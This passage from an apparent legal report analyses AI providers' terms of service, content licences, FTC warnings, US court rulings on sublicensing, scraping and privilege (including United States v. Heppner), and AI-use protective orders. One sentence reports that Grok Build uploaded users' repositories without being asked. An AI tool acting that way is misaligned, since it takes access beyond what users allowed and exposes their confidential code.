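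American courts have been sceptical of changes that customers never heard about. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company had posted a new contract containing an arbitration clause on its website, and a customer kept using the service without seeing it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the new contract did not bind him, because customers have no duty to keep checking for changed terms and nobody can accept an offer without knowing of it. Zoom's policy of posting changes and treating use as consent looks vulnerable to the same argument, at least for customers it did not notify.

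Adobe's pop-up and WeTransfer's email avoided that problem. The pop-up required a click, though customers who refused would have lost access to their tools in the middle of a job. The email gave customers nearly four weeks to leave, if they read it.

It's less clear whether a new licence covers content uploaded under an old one, and the answer depends partly on the wording. Adobe's 2018 customers granted the licence "when you upload", which ties each file to the terms in force on the day of upload. A grant over "your Content" with no date more naturally covers everything still on the company's servers. If the developer had stored five years of designs with a company that used the undated wording and then clicked "accept", the company could argue that she had licensed all of them on the new terms. She would reply that nobody told her accepting would also license her earlier designs.

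A Texas case gives her some support. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal judge refused to enforce an arbitration clause because Blockbuster, a video rental chain, could change its terms at any time and nothing stopped it from applying the changes to earlier disputes. Adobe's current terms avoid this objection because changes don't apply to disputes that arose before the company posted them. Both *Douglas* and *Harris* concerned arbitration, so they are only a guide to how a court would treat a licence that a company widened retroactively.

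When a company narrows a licence, the older, broader one may still cover content that users have already uploaded. Someone who joined WeTransfer in early July 2025 granted a perpetual licence over anything she sent in the next two weeks. The replacement clause, as Digital Camera World quoted it, doesn't expressly end that licence. She could argue that the new clause replaced the old one, and WeTransfer, having just apologised for the wording, would be unlikely to resist. Adobe's terms are clearer because they "replace and supersede all prior versions".

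### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

A change to a company's terms can be valid as a contract and still break consumer law. In the United States, the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024), the agency's staff published a blog post on 13 February 2024 about companies that rewrite their terms to obtain data for AI. The staff warned that it may be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms or privacy policy.

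The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) explained that a company acts unfairly if, without the consumer's express consent, it applies a major change to data it has already collected. It also acts deceptively if it had promised to tell people about major changes and didn't. A customer's continued use would therefore not be enough to apply the change to old data, even where it would be enough to change the contract.

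The FTC post relied on two cases. In 2004 the agency charged Gateway Learning, the seller of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, with changing its privacy policy to let it share customers' data with other companies, without notifying customers or getting their consent. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company that had widened the range of companies that could receive customers' data. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the agency's theory. Neither case involved AI or a copyright licence, but the reasoning applies easily to a company that collects files for hosting and later wants to train AI on them.

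Adobe came closest of the three to the situation in the FTC's warning. It changed its terms in February 2024, but most customers didn't notice until June. If Adobe had started training Firefly in April on pictures customers had uploaded the year before, the FTC would have had a strong case. WeTransfer's email would have made it difficult to accuse the company of secrecy, but the FTC could still have asked whether an email was enough to obtain consent for files people had already sent.

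In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete users' pictures and the facial recognition models it had built from them. A user's deletion request usually can't remove a model already trained on the data.

Under its new leadership, the FTC removed four years of business guidance from its website in 2025, according to Common Dreams, and later removed at least three posts about AI. Its February 2024 warning was apparently still online in May 2026, and PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) cited it in June as a current risk for software companies. The warning is a staff post, so it doesn't bind anyone, and the FTC Act would apply in the same way without it.

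The FTC's enforcement priorities matter more, and they have shifted. In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Anthony DiResta writes that the agency avoids restricting AI products as such but still pursues companies that mislead people. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because the original complaint had not shown a breach of the FTC Act. It also took action against three companies that advertised a service called "Active Listening". The companies claimed that the service targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices, and that those people had opted in. The FTC alleged that both claims were false and that the service only resold email lists. Under the proposed orders, one company would pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each.

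In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company that steers its AI's answers towards hidden aims may be deceiving people. A company can avoid this by disclosing the aims clearly, but not by burying them in its terms of service. The proposal is about the accuracy of answers and doesn't mention licences, but an agency that holds this view would find it hard to accept a clause deep in the same terms as adequate notice of AI training. The current FTC would probably act against a company that broke an explicit promise not to train on user content. It's harder to predict what it would do about a company that made no promise and quietly widened its licence.

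### Whether a service needs broad wording

The companies argued that people had misread ordinary legal language. They were partly right, because a clause listing the acts needed to store and show a file can sound alarming. Belsky's example was the thumbnail, a small version of a picture that Adobe has to create from the customer's file. In ITPro's *Zoom rejects claims AI training policy is mandatory after users vent confusion*, Zoom's chief product officer, Smita Hashim, gave the example of webinar invitations, which Zoom scans for spam and fraud even though the customer owns the text.

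A licence can also be too narrow. One that only let Zoom transmit video would not let it summarise a meeting, even for a customer who had asked for a summary. A company that listed each feature separately would have to amend its contract whenever it added one.

The rewritten clauses avoid both difficulties. Adobe kept almost all the alarming verbs but gave an example for each. It may "create derivative works", for instance to make a thumbnail or remove a background. It may display a picture publicly where the customer directs, but not to advertise Adobe. It may sublicense these rights only to companies that act on its behalf, such as its server providers. Zoom's list includes uses "authorized or instructed by you", which covers a new feature as soon as the customer turns it on. Neither company needs a licence covering all purposes to run its service.

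The word "perpetual" is harder to defend. Zoom might need to keep a message available to its recipient after the sender closes her account, but a licence that lasts as long as the recipient keeps the message would be enough. Zoom gives departing customers 30 days to retrieve their content and then deletes it on its usual schedule, so a licence with no end date mostly covers files Zoom no longer has. Adobe's general licence does not use the word, and WeTransfer removed it.

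The word "improve" is the most likely to cause the next dispute. PYMNTS noted that clauses written before generative AI to let suppliers "improve" or "enhance" their products can extend to training. It also cited figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, showing that 92% of AI contracts claimed rights over data beyond what the service required, compared with 63% across the market. Adobe's approach is the most careful of the three because it limits improvement to internal analysis, lets customers refuse and separately rules out generative training.

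Adobe claimed broader rights in its additional terms for generative AI (Adobe (2024)), which took effect on 4 June 2024, in the week of the protest. They gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence "for any purpose" over text prompts from people without a paid subscription, and over the resulting outputs. As an example, Adobe said it might show the prompts and pictures to other users, who could build on them. It advised anyone who objected to buy a subscription. Paying customers could use the same kind of feature without granting that licence, so Adobe evidently didn't need it to make the generator work.

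## American courts on photographs, sublicences and scraped posts

Zoom, Adobe and WeTransfer rewrote their clauses before any court had to interpret them. American judges have interpreted the licences that Twitter and Instagram take over users' posts, mainly because news companies used photographers' pictures without permission. No American court appears to have decided how far an AI assistant's licence over prompts or files extends, so the social media cases are the closest guide. *United States v. Heppner* involved Claude's terms but concerned confidentiality.

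### A licence to Twitter and a news agency's claim

Daniel Morel, a photojournalist, photographed the aftermath of the Haiti earthquake in January 2010 and posted the pictures on Twitter through TwitPic, a separate image-hosting service. Another user copied them and posted them as his own. The French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) credited that user and passed the pictures to Getty Images, which supplied the Washington Post. When Morel complained, AFP sued him. It argued that by accepting Twitter's terms he had licensed the pictures to AFP as well as to Twitter.

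Judge Alison Nathan rejected this in January 2013. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Holds That Twitter's Terms of Service Did Not Create a Third-Party Beneficiary License* reports that she found both AFP and the Post had infringed Morel's copyrights. According to her opinion, as quoted in Techdirt's *Court, Once Again, Explains To AFP That Twitter's Terms Don't Give It* (2013), Twitter's terms granted the licence to Twitter and its partners, and AFP did not claim to be a partner. It claimed to be a *third-party beneficiary*, an outsider whom the parties to a contract intend to benefit.

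Nathan found nothing in the contract that "necessarily required" a licence for AFP. Twitter could easily have written one, but its terms described only what Twitter and its partners might do. Twitter also assured users in those terms that "what's yours is yours", which would have meant nothing if any outsider could take a picture off Twitter and sell it. Nathan did not define what other people may do with a tweet, but she reasoned that permission for some kinds of reuse did not include permission to remove pictures from Twitter and license them to customers.

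A jury decided in November 2013 that AFP and Getty had infringed wilfully. *Memorandum & Order* (Nathan, 2014) records that it awarded $1.2 million in *statutory damages*, the maximum for eight pictures, and $20,000 for violations of the law on copyright information. A copyright owner may choose statutory damages instead of compensation for a proven loss. The jury put the actual damages and the infringers' profits at about $304,000. Morel had hoped for far more than he was awarded, but Nathan had ruled that the statute allows one award per picture however many times someone infringes it. She upheld the verdict in August 2014. Willkie's *Court Upholds Landmark Jury Verdict* (2014), a statement by Morel's lawyers, reports that over 1,000 subscribers and licensees received the pictures.

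The developer could not expect an award like that for her draft contract. Statutory damages are generally available only for works registered before the infringement began, so she would have to prove her losses from the copying or the infringer's profits from it.

Morel's case would help a user against a stranger who copied her work. If SpaceXSI displayed her chat in a public forum, as its terms allow, a rival who copied her payment clause from the page could not rely on the licence she gave SpaceXSI. She would have less protection on services whose terms license other users directly. OpenAI gives users of a published GPT permission to copy and adapt its answers, and Midjourney lets users remix each other's pictures, so these users have the express permission that AFP lacked.

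### Proof that the platform passed its rights on

Publishers that *embed* Instagram posts have a better argument than AFP had, because Instagram supplies the embedding tool. The publisher puts code in its article, and the reader's browser fetches the picture from Instagram's server and shows it on the publisher's page. Instagram's terms at the time gave the company "a non-exclusive, royalty-free, transferable, sub-licensable, worldwide license" to use, distribute and display what people posted.

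Stephanie Sinclair, a professional photographer, turned down the news site Mashable's offer of $50 for one of her pictures. Mashable then embedded her Instagram post of the picture in an article about female photographers, and she sued. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the case in April 2020. She found that Sinclair had authorised Instagram to sublicense the picture when she posted it publicly, and that Mashable held a valid sublicence, as Loeb & Loeb's *Sinclair v. Ziff Davis, LLC* (2020) explains. Sinclair could have ended Instagram's right to sublicense by making the post private, according to the Digital Media Licensing Association's *S.D.N.Y. Holds that Publishers May Embed Content Publicly Posted on Instagram Platform*.

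Seven weeks later another judge of the same court reached a different result on similar facts. Elliot McGucken had photographed a lake that appeared briefly in Death Valley. Newsweek asked to use the picture, got no answer and embedded his Instagram post. Judge Katherine Failla agreed that Instagram had the right to sublicense the picture but did not find it clear that Instagram had done so, so she let the claim proceed.

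In *Sinclair v. Ziff Davis, LLC*, Wood (2020) still held that Sinclair had authorised Instagram to grant sublicences, but no longer accepted that Instagram had granted one to Mashable. A licence requires the licensor's "explicit consent", a rule she took from cases including *Gardner v. Nike*. Instagram had written only that its tools existed to "help broadcasters and publishers discover content, get digital rights to media" and share it. That could mean that publishers receive the rights through Instagram, or that they can use the tools to find the owner and ask for the rights. Wood reopened the claim against Mashable.

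Sinclair also argued that she had never agreed to Instagram's terms and had received nothing in return for her licence. Wood dismissed these arguments as either without merit or raised too late.

Instagram's statement on sublicensing supported the photographers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Instagram and Embedding Photos* quotes the company as saying that its terms allow it to grant a sublicence, but that "we do not grant one for our embeds API", the software used for embedding.

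In *McGucken v. Newsweek LLC*, both sides asked for judgment without a trial, and Failla (2022) refused both. Instagram had licensed publishers to use its "Platform", which it defined to include "content". But it used a different term, "User Content", for what people post, and it made publishers promise that they had secured all the rights they needed. She thought a jury could find that these terms gave publishers a sublicence to users' posts, or that they did not. A jury could also find an implied sublicence, because Instagram's help page explained how to embed "photos and videos from public profiles".

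The wording on outputs in Grok's October 2026 licence has a similar flaw, and a judge who followed Failla might well let a jury decide what it means.

Instagram has since rewritten its policy to require publishers to obtain all necessary rights from the owner. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Instagram Embedding Cases Continue to Vex the Courts* (2022) concludes that publishers now have no express licence and should be wary of relying on an implied one. In California they may not need a licence, because the Ninth Circuit holds that a website doesn't display a picture if it only directs the browser to another company's server. Failla declined to follow that test.

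The photographers' claims survived only because Instagram's dealings with publishers were unclear, and an AI company can avoid that problem with a signed contract. If SpaceXSI sold the developer's draft to a publisher of legal templates under a written sublicence, neither ruling would help her, because her licence to SpaceXSI expressly allows sublicensing. If OpenAI sold the draft, the buyer would struggle to show that OpenAI had the right to sublicense it, because OpenAI's Terms of Use don't mention such a right.

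The burden of proof could decide such a case. A company that relies on a licence has to prove that the licence exists, as Failla noted. But if both sides agree that a licence exists and dispute only its scope, federal courts in New York generally put the burden on the copyright owner. If the developer claimed that OpenAI had used her draft outside its listed purposes, she might have to prove it with records that only OpenAI holds.

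Instagram's clause also required it to use content in ways "consistent with your privacy and application settings", which made the settings part of the licence. This protection is less certain in Grok's terms, because SpaceXSI deals with the training setting in a separate sentence. A court could treat that sentence as a limit on the licence, so that exceeding it would infringe copyright, or as a separate promise, so that breaking it would only be a breach of contract. The Ninth Circuit explained this distinction in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010).

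### X's attempt to keep others from copying posts

X sells access to its users' posts, and it tried to use its terms to stop another company from copying them. Bright Data collects public information from websites with automated tools, a practice known as *scraping*, and sells the data and the tools. X sued Bright Data in July 2023, partly for breaking the ban on scraping in X's terms.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed X's claims on 9 May 2024. X's users keep ownership of their posts and give X a "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free license (with the right to sublicense)". As a non-exclusive licensee, X had no right to stop others from copying the posts. Alsup saw X's ban on scraping as an attempt to gain that right by other means.

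He held that federal copyright law overrode the attempt under *conflict preemption*. Contract claims arise under state law, and a court must reject a state-law claim that obstructs Congress's purpose in passing a federal statute. X's claims would have let it exclude others from copying posts, a power that copyright law gives to the posts' owners. They would also have blocked *fair use*, which is copying that the law allows without permission for purposes such as news reporting and research, and restricted the copying of user names, likes and short comments, which copyright leaves free to copy.

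Alsup considered why X had not taken ownership of the posts or an exclusive licence. US law shields websites from much of the liability for what other people publish on them, and X could have lost that protection by owning the posts. This may be one reason so few online services demand an assignment like the one the property-listings company took from estate agents. The reason applies less to an AI company's outputs, which the company's own model generates.

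X tried again with new lawyers, but in November Alsup (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, rejected its claims about copying for a second time. X now conceded that users could license their posts to Bright Data themselves, which in his view weakened its case. He compared Bright Data to a historian who takes the facts and quotations from another historian's manuscript but none of its original writing. Copyright doesn't protect the labour of collecting those facts and quotations. He allowed claims about access to X's servers, because X now alleged that scrapers overloaded them and forced it to spend more than $100 million a year on extra capacity.

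The copying decision comes from one trial judge and binds no other court. Alsup acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit had not ruled on the question. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), a guest post on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog by a scholar who had argued for this approach, described the ruling as one of very few to apply conflict preemption to a contract. Other courts usually ask whether the contract claim is equivalent to a copyright claim, and many decide that it isn't, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, although it assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings.

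If other judges follow Alsup, some of the AI companies' own restrictions could become unenforceable. The law firm Davis Polk (2024) warned that the ruling endangers any term that limits the use of data a company neither owns nor holds under an exclusive licence, including terms meant to keep the data out of AI training. OpenAI bans some kinds of training on outputs that it has assigned to its users, and Suno restricts the sale of songs that copyright might not protect. Users could argue that these bans restrict material that Congress left free for anyone to use. The companies would cite *ProCD*, whose facts are close to Suno's.

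Under the ruling, the developer keeps control of her draft against everyone except the provider. If a scraper copied it from a public page, the copyright claim would be hers, not SpaceXSI's. The ruling covered only posts that X had made publicly available, so it would not protect someone who broke into private chats.

In a similar dispute over AI training, Reddit, a discussion site whose users also keep ownership of their posts, sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped the site to train Claude. Reddit relies partly on its user agreement, so Anthropic has reason to argue that copyright law overrides the claim.

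### How long a licence lasts

None of these rulings depended on how long the licence lasted. The closest appellate decisions on the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable" are still *Nano-Proprietary* and *Provider Meds*, in which the Fifth Circuit gave weight to the wording of patent licences. American law has no general rule against a permanent copyright licence, and neither Wood nor Failla suggested that the users' grant to Instagram was too broad to enforce.

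The outcome is harder to predict when a licence has no stated duration, like the permission that OpenAI and Anthropic take. Under the law of many states, either side may end a contract that has no fixed term, so the developer might expect to withdraw her permission by closing her account. But in *Rano v. Sipa Press* (1993), a photographer who had licensed his pictures to an agency with no end date tried to stop it from using them, and the Ninth Circuit held that he could not withdraw at will during the first thirty-five years. The court reasoned that the federal right to end a grant after that period displaced the state rule. He could still have ended the licence earlier for a serious breach.

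The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits rejected this reasoning in 1999, in disputes over a rock band's records and a radio station's jingles. They read the federal right as allowing authors to end long licences, without setting a minimum term. Their reading is better because Congress created the right to protect authors. But *Rano* means that in California the absence of the word "perpetual" may protect a ChatGPT user less than it seems to.

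The answer is no clearer when there is no clause and a court has to infer a licence from the parties' conduct. *Implied Copyright Licenses* (2014) lists several questions that the leading case left open, including whether the owner can terminate such a licence and whether its holder can transfer it. A written clause therefore has some value for a provider even if it grants no more than a court would infer.

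An author can end even an expressly irrevocable licence after about thirty-five years, but only for rights under US law, so SpaceXSI could keep using the developer's draft in Germany and Ireland. She would have to serve a signed notice between two and ten years before the date she chose, and record a copy with the Copyright Office. An author can't grant rights in a file that doesn't exist yet, so the thirty-five years for each later file probably start when she creates it. After ten years of using Grok, she could have thousands of different dates to track.

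It's also unsettled whether a trained model is a derivative work of the texts it was trained on, and so whether the exception for derivative works lets the provider keep using the model after a user ends her licence. An AI company has good reason to deny that its model is a derivative work when authors sue it for infringement, which would make it awkward to claim the exception against a user.

### Whether a licence can be too unfair to enforce

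American courts can refuse to enforce a contract term that is *unconscionable*, meaning grossly unfair. If the developer sued for infringement and SpaceXSI pleaded its licence, she would reply that the clause is unconscionable. California courts look at how the parties made the contract, for instance whether the company buried the term in a take-it-or-leave-it document, and at whether the term itself is harshly one-sided. A strong case on one of these points can make up for a weaker case on the other.

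A consumer could easily show that she had no chance to negotiate. She would find it harder to show that the licence is harsh enough, because she keeps ownership, can still sell her work and receives a useful service, often free. In her favour, the licence allows use "for any purpose", which goes far beyond what an assistant needs, as the company's enterprise contract shows. SpaceXSI also combines the licence with a $100 liability cap, a one-year deadline and an indemnity.

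Courts have used the doctrine of unconscionability mostly against arbitration clauses. In *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to enforce the arbitration clause in the terms of Second Life, an online virtual world. No American court appears to have struck down a licence over user content as unconscionable.

Grok's terms choose Texas law, under which a court asks whether the clause was unconscionable when the parties made the contract. What the company did afterwards therefore matters much less than what the clause allowed, and SpaceXSI could not save the clause by pointing out that it had never printed anyone's contract in an advertisement. If the developer won, a judge might still enforce part of the licence, such as the right to store and process her files, but not the rest.

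### Suits over training on users' content

Users who sue over AI training have to find out what the company did with their content. In January 2025 a paying LinkedIn subscriber sued the company, alleging that it had disclosed customers' private messages to others for AI training. He dropped the case within two weeks, after LinkedIn showed his lawyers evidence that it had not used private messages in this way. A proposed class action filed in November 2025 accuses Figma, which makes design software, of training AI on customers' designs without their permission. In 2024 Figma switched training on by default for its cheaper plans and off for its more expensive ones. It denies using customers' data without authorisation.

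Even users who can prove that a provider trained on their prompts may get little help from copyright. In June 2025 Judge Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, though he did not excuse its library of pirated copies. If other courts applied this reasoning to prompts, a provider could train on them without a licence. The comparison is imperfect, because those books had been published, unlike the developer's draft, and courts are slower to find fair use of unpublished work.

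If fair use did cover prompts, users would have to rely on the provider's promise not to train on them. A provider might cite *Bright Data* to argue that copyright law overrides that promise because it takes away fair use. The argument would probably fail, because Alsup objected to terms that restricted the public at large, and a provider that promises not to train gives up only its own rights.

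## United States v. Heppner: what Claude's terms did to confidentiality

A provider's rights over user content can hurt a user in a dispute that doesn't involve the provider. In February 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan cited Anthropic's privacy policy as one reason why a man accused of fraud couldn't keep his chats with Claude from prosecutors. Anthropic wasn't a party to the case, and nobody alleged that it had misused the chats.

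### Thirty-one documents

Bradley Heppner had chaired GWG Holdings, a listed company that went bankrupt in 2022. In 2025 he received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was the target of a criminal investigation. He then used Claude to write reports on his defence, including the factual and legal arguments he might make. When the FBI arrested him that November, agents searched his home and seized about thirty-one documents recording these chats.

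Heppner's lawyers claimed that the documents were privileged. They argued that he had typed in things he learned from them, had written the reports to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them. But they conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. Judge Rakoff ruled for the government on 10 February and gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). He believed that no American court had decided the question before.

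*Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. Rakoff found at least two of these elements missing, and possibly all three. Claude is not a lawyer, and he said this "alone disposes of Heppner's claim of privilege".

Rakoff thought the purpose of the chats was a closer question. If the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as an accountant working for a law firm can. Because Heppner acted on his own, Rakoff asked only whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When the government asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, Claude answered that it wasn't a lawyer. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

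### The passages in the privacy policy

Anthropic's policy came in on the question of confidentiality. Rakoff relied on the privacy policy of 19 February 2025 and did not discuss the licence or the ownership clauses in the consumer terms. He drew four points from the policy:

- Anthropic collects users' inputs and Claude's outputs.
- It uses this data to train Claude.
- It reserves the right to disclose the data to third parties, including government regulators.
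- It may disclose personal data "in connection with claims, disputes[,] or litigation", which Rakoff took to include cases where no subpoena compels it.

The judge also cited an earlier order from the same court, in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, which found that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily give to a platform that keeps them. He concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality.

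The policy supported one of Rakoff's three reasons, and he had already called another sufficient, so Heppner would have lost even if Anthropic had promised him complete secrecy.

The policy may matter more in a footnote about information Heppner had received from his lawyers, which could have been privileged before he typed it into Claude. Rakoff wrote that Heppner gave up any such privilege by typing it in, as he would have by telling any other outsider, and that the policy gave him no reason to expect the information would stay confidential. Baker Botts' *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged* warns that an employee who pastes a lawyer's message into a consumer chatbot may lose the privilege in the original message as well as in the chat.

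One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and an appeal court may yet review this one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025), a jury convicted Heppner on 7 May 2026 of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and lying to auditors. In October the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date. *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026) reports that he had changed lawyers and plans to appeal. The Claude documents may matter little in an appeal. Law360's *USA v. Heppner* reports that Rakoff suggested they could cause problems if the government used them at trial. If the jury never saw them, a mistake about privilege would be unlikely to undo the verdict.

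### A right that nobody exercised

The FBI took the documents from Heppner's home, not from Anthropic. Rakoff did not find that Anthropic had trained a model on the chats, read them or passed them to anyone. He also did not ask whether Heppner had allowed training, although until the autumn of 2025 Anthropic generally did not train on a consumer's chats unless the consumer agreed or Anthropic had flagged the chat for safety review.

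None of this affected the result, because the test is what a person could reasonably expect when the communication took place. A user who has accepted a policy that permits disclosure can't easily claim later that he expected secrecy, even if the company never discloses anything.

Providers can use the same sentence in their own defence. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a judge in August 2026 to dismiss a user's privacy suit. OpenAI argued that she had consented to terms and a privacy policy in which it warns users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties.

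### Two litigants without lawyers

*Work-product protection* lets a party withhold material prepared for a lawsuit from its opponent. Rakoff refused this protection too, for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's policy. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner wrote them, though they later affected it. Rakoff disagreed with a 2021 decision by a magistrate judge of his court, which had protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) called this part of the ruling surprising.

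On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in Detroit, reached the opposite result on work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment claim, and her former employer demanded everything concerning her use of AI tools in the case. Patti refused, partly because the employer had asked too late, and said its "preoccupation" with her use of AI needed to stop.

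The employer argued that Warner had given up her work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that a litigant loses that protection only by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to put the material in an opponent's hands. He added that generative AI programs are "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere ...".

The two rulings conflict less than they seem, as Above the Law also suggested. Patti cited the rule that voluntary disclosure to any third party waives attorney-client privilege, but he did not decide whether ChatGPT counts as a third party for that purpose, and he did not need to look at OpenAI's terms. Permission to train on a chat or share it with contractors hardly makes an opponent more likely to receive the chat, so the provider's permissions threaten privilege far more than work product.

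Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell followed Patti in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), a discrimination case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. She distinguished *Heppner* because the federal rule for civil cases protects what "a party" prepares, not only what lawyers prepare. She also reasoned that someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate, so the gap between Heppner and his lawyers did not exist in Morgan's case. Her first reason would help a civil litigant who has a lawyer but uses Claude on his own initiative, but her second would not.

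### The objection from Gmail

Email, shared documents and online backups also pass through companies that reserve rights over them. Google's licence, for instance, covers Gmail as well as Gemini. If that licence defeated confidentiality, a client would lose privilege by writing to her lawyer from a Gmail account, and American courts generally don't take that view.

Braswell pressed this point in *Morgan*, asking whether everyone with a Gmail account had forfeited all confidentiality. She cited decisions that people can reasonably expect privacy in emails held by their provider and in location records held by their phone company. She acknowledged that those decisions concerned police searches, which fall under different rules. But she thought the case for privacy might be stronger for chatbots than for email, because companies design chatbots to build trust and draw out personal information.

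Rakoff had considered a version of the objection, from commentators who compare prompts to text typed into an online word processor. He replied that using a word processor does not make a text privileged, and that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship". That is a good answer to the claim that a chat with Claude is privileged in itself, but it doesn't answer the objection about confidentiality. When a client drafts a letter to her lawyer in an online word processor, the privilege comes from her relationship with the lawyer, and the software only has to leave it intact.

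A better reply looks at what the company does with the text. An email host carries a message to someone else, whereas a chatbot's user is talking to the provider's own system. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling on this basis. Training also uses the text to build a product that answers other people's questions. The passage Rakoff cited on training therefore distinguishes Claude from an email service better than those on disclosure, since email companies also reserve the right to hand over data in legal disputes. The objection seems right that the possibility of disclosure to an authority or in a lawsuit shouldn't be enough to end confidentiality.

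### Business accounts and the training setting

A business contract removes some of the grounds for the *Heppner* ruling but not all. Baker Botts argues that a contract that guarantees confidentiality, bars training and restricts disclosure may support a different result on privilege. But Claude is not a lawyer under either a business or a consumer contract, so Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) extends the ruling's reasoning to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. A business contract would help most in the situation in Rakoff's footnote, where a user pastes in advice that is already privileged.

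Switching off training in a consumer account would help less, because it would deal with the passage on training, subject to any exceptions, but not the passages on disclosure. Rakoff's opinion doesn't cover how much difference opting out would make.

Courts have distinguished between account types more clearly in *protective orders*, which restrict what parties may do with each other's confidential documents during a lawsuit. Braswell thought AI users could expect some privacy, but in *Morgan* she barred both sides from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless a contract forbids the provider from training on it or disclosing it beyond what is needed to provide the service. The provider must also delete the material on request. She accepted that this would rule out most free and cheap tools, and that the business accounts that qualify may cost more than a litigant without a lawyer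 can afford.

A Kansas court had gone further five days earlier, in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*. It barred the parties from using public AI tools on any document exchanged in the case, confidential or not, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026). The court accepted that it is "practically impossible" to retrieve data from a public tool that has trained on it. The parties could still use "closed" tools.

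Paying for a business plan isn't always enough. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided in Kansas on 2 December 2026, Alan Tillman was defending himself in a trademark case. An order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool, including that he could delete the files from the tool. He certified nothing, but gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder on his computer that contained the files. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that he ran Codex through a ChatGPT account at Business level or above.

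Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing, but the judge held that giving the program access to the folder was submitting the files. The judge barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay the company's costs of seeking sanctions. Tillman had admitted that he could not certify how the provider's retention and backup systems worked, and few customers of any AI service could. A provider might also use the judge's reasoning to argue that a user who opens a folder to an assistant has "submitted" its contents under a licence. But Tillman knew what he was giving access to, unlike the Grok Build users whose repositories the tool uploaded without being asked.

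### Source code in a consumer account

The same mechanism may threaten trade secrets. American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the right. None of the rulings on AI tools described here decided a trade-secret claim, so they don't establish that this rule applies to secrets typed into a chatbot.

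Suppose the developer pastes her employer's module into her personal Claude account to find a bug. A year later a colleague takes the module to a competitor, and the employer sues. The competitor could argue that the code stopped being secret when she gave it to Anthropic, which may train on it, may disclose it in some circumstances, and made no promise to her employer.

The employer can reasonably reply that the developer had no authority to give up its secret, and that the law requires only reasonable precautions. A single paste against company rules, with no sign that any outsider saw the code, probably wouldn't end the protection. The employer's position would be much worse if it knew that its programmers used personal accounts every day and did nothing to stop it. The developer's own scripts are also more exposed, because she owns them and chose to disclose them.

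The breadth of the licence should affect the argument. Claude's consumer terms don't naturally permit publication of the module. Grok's terms let SpaceXSI display user submissions in public forums for any purpose, and it's hard to call code secret after handing it to a company on those terms. Even a list of permitted purposes is not a promise of confidentiality, so companies that care about their code ask for one in the contract.

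*Morgan* gives the competitor some support. The confidential information that Braswell kept out of ordinary AI accounts included trade secrets. If a consumer account is too risky for an opponent's secrets, a court could decide that a company has not taken reasonable measures to protect its own secrets when it lets its staff paste them there.

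## French and German judgments against Twitter, Google and Facebook

Unlike American courts so far, courts in Paris and Berlin have struck down licences over user content, in cases against Twitter, Google and Facebook. Consumer associations brought all the cases, because in France and Germany they can challenge a company's standard terms without first finding a user who has suffered harm. The judges therefore ruled on the wording of the licences. None of the cases involved an AI assistant, but Google's licence was struck down even though it was limited to listed purposes, as the licences for ChatGPT and Gemini are now.

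### Twitter in Paris

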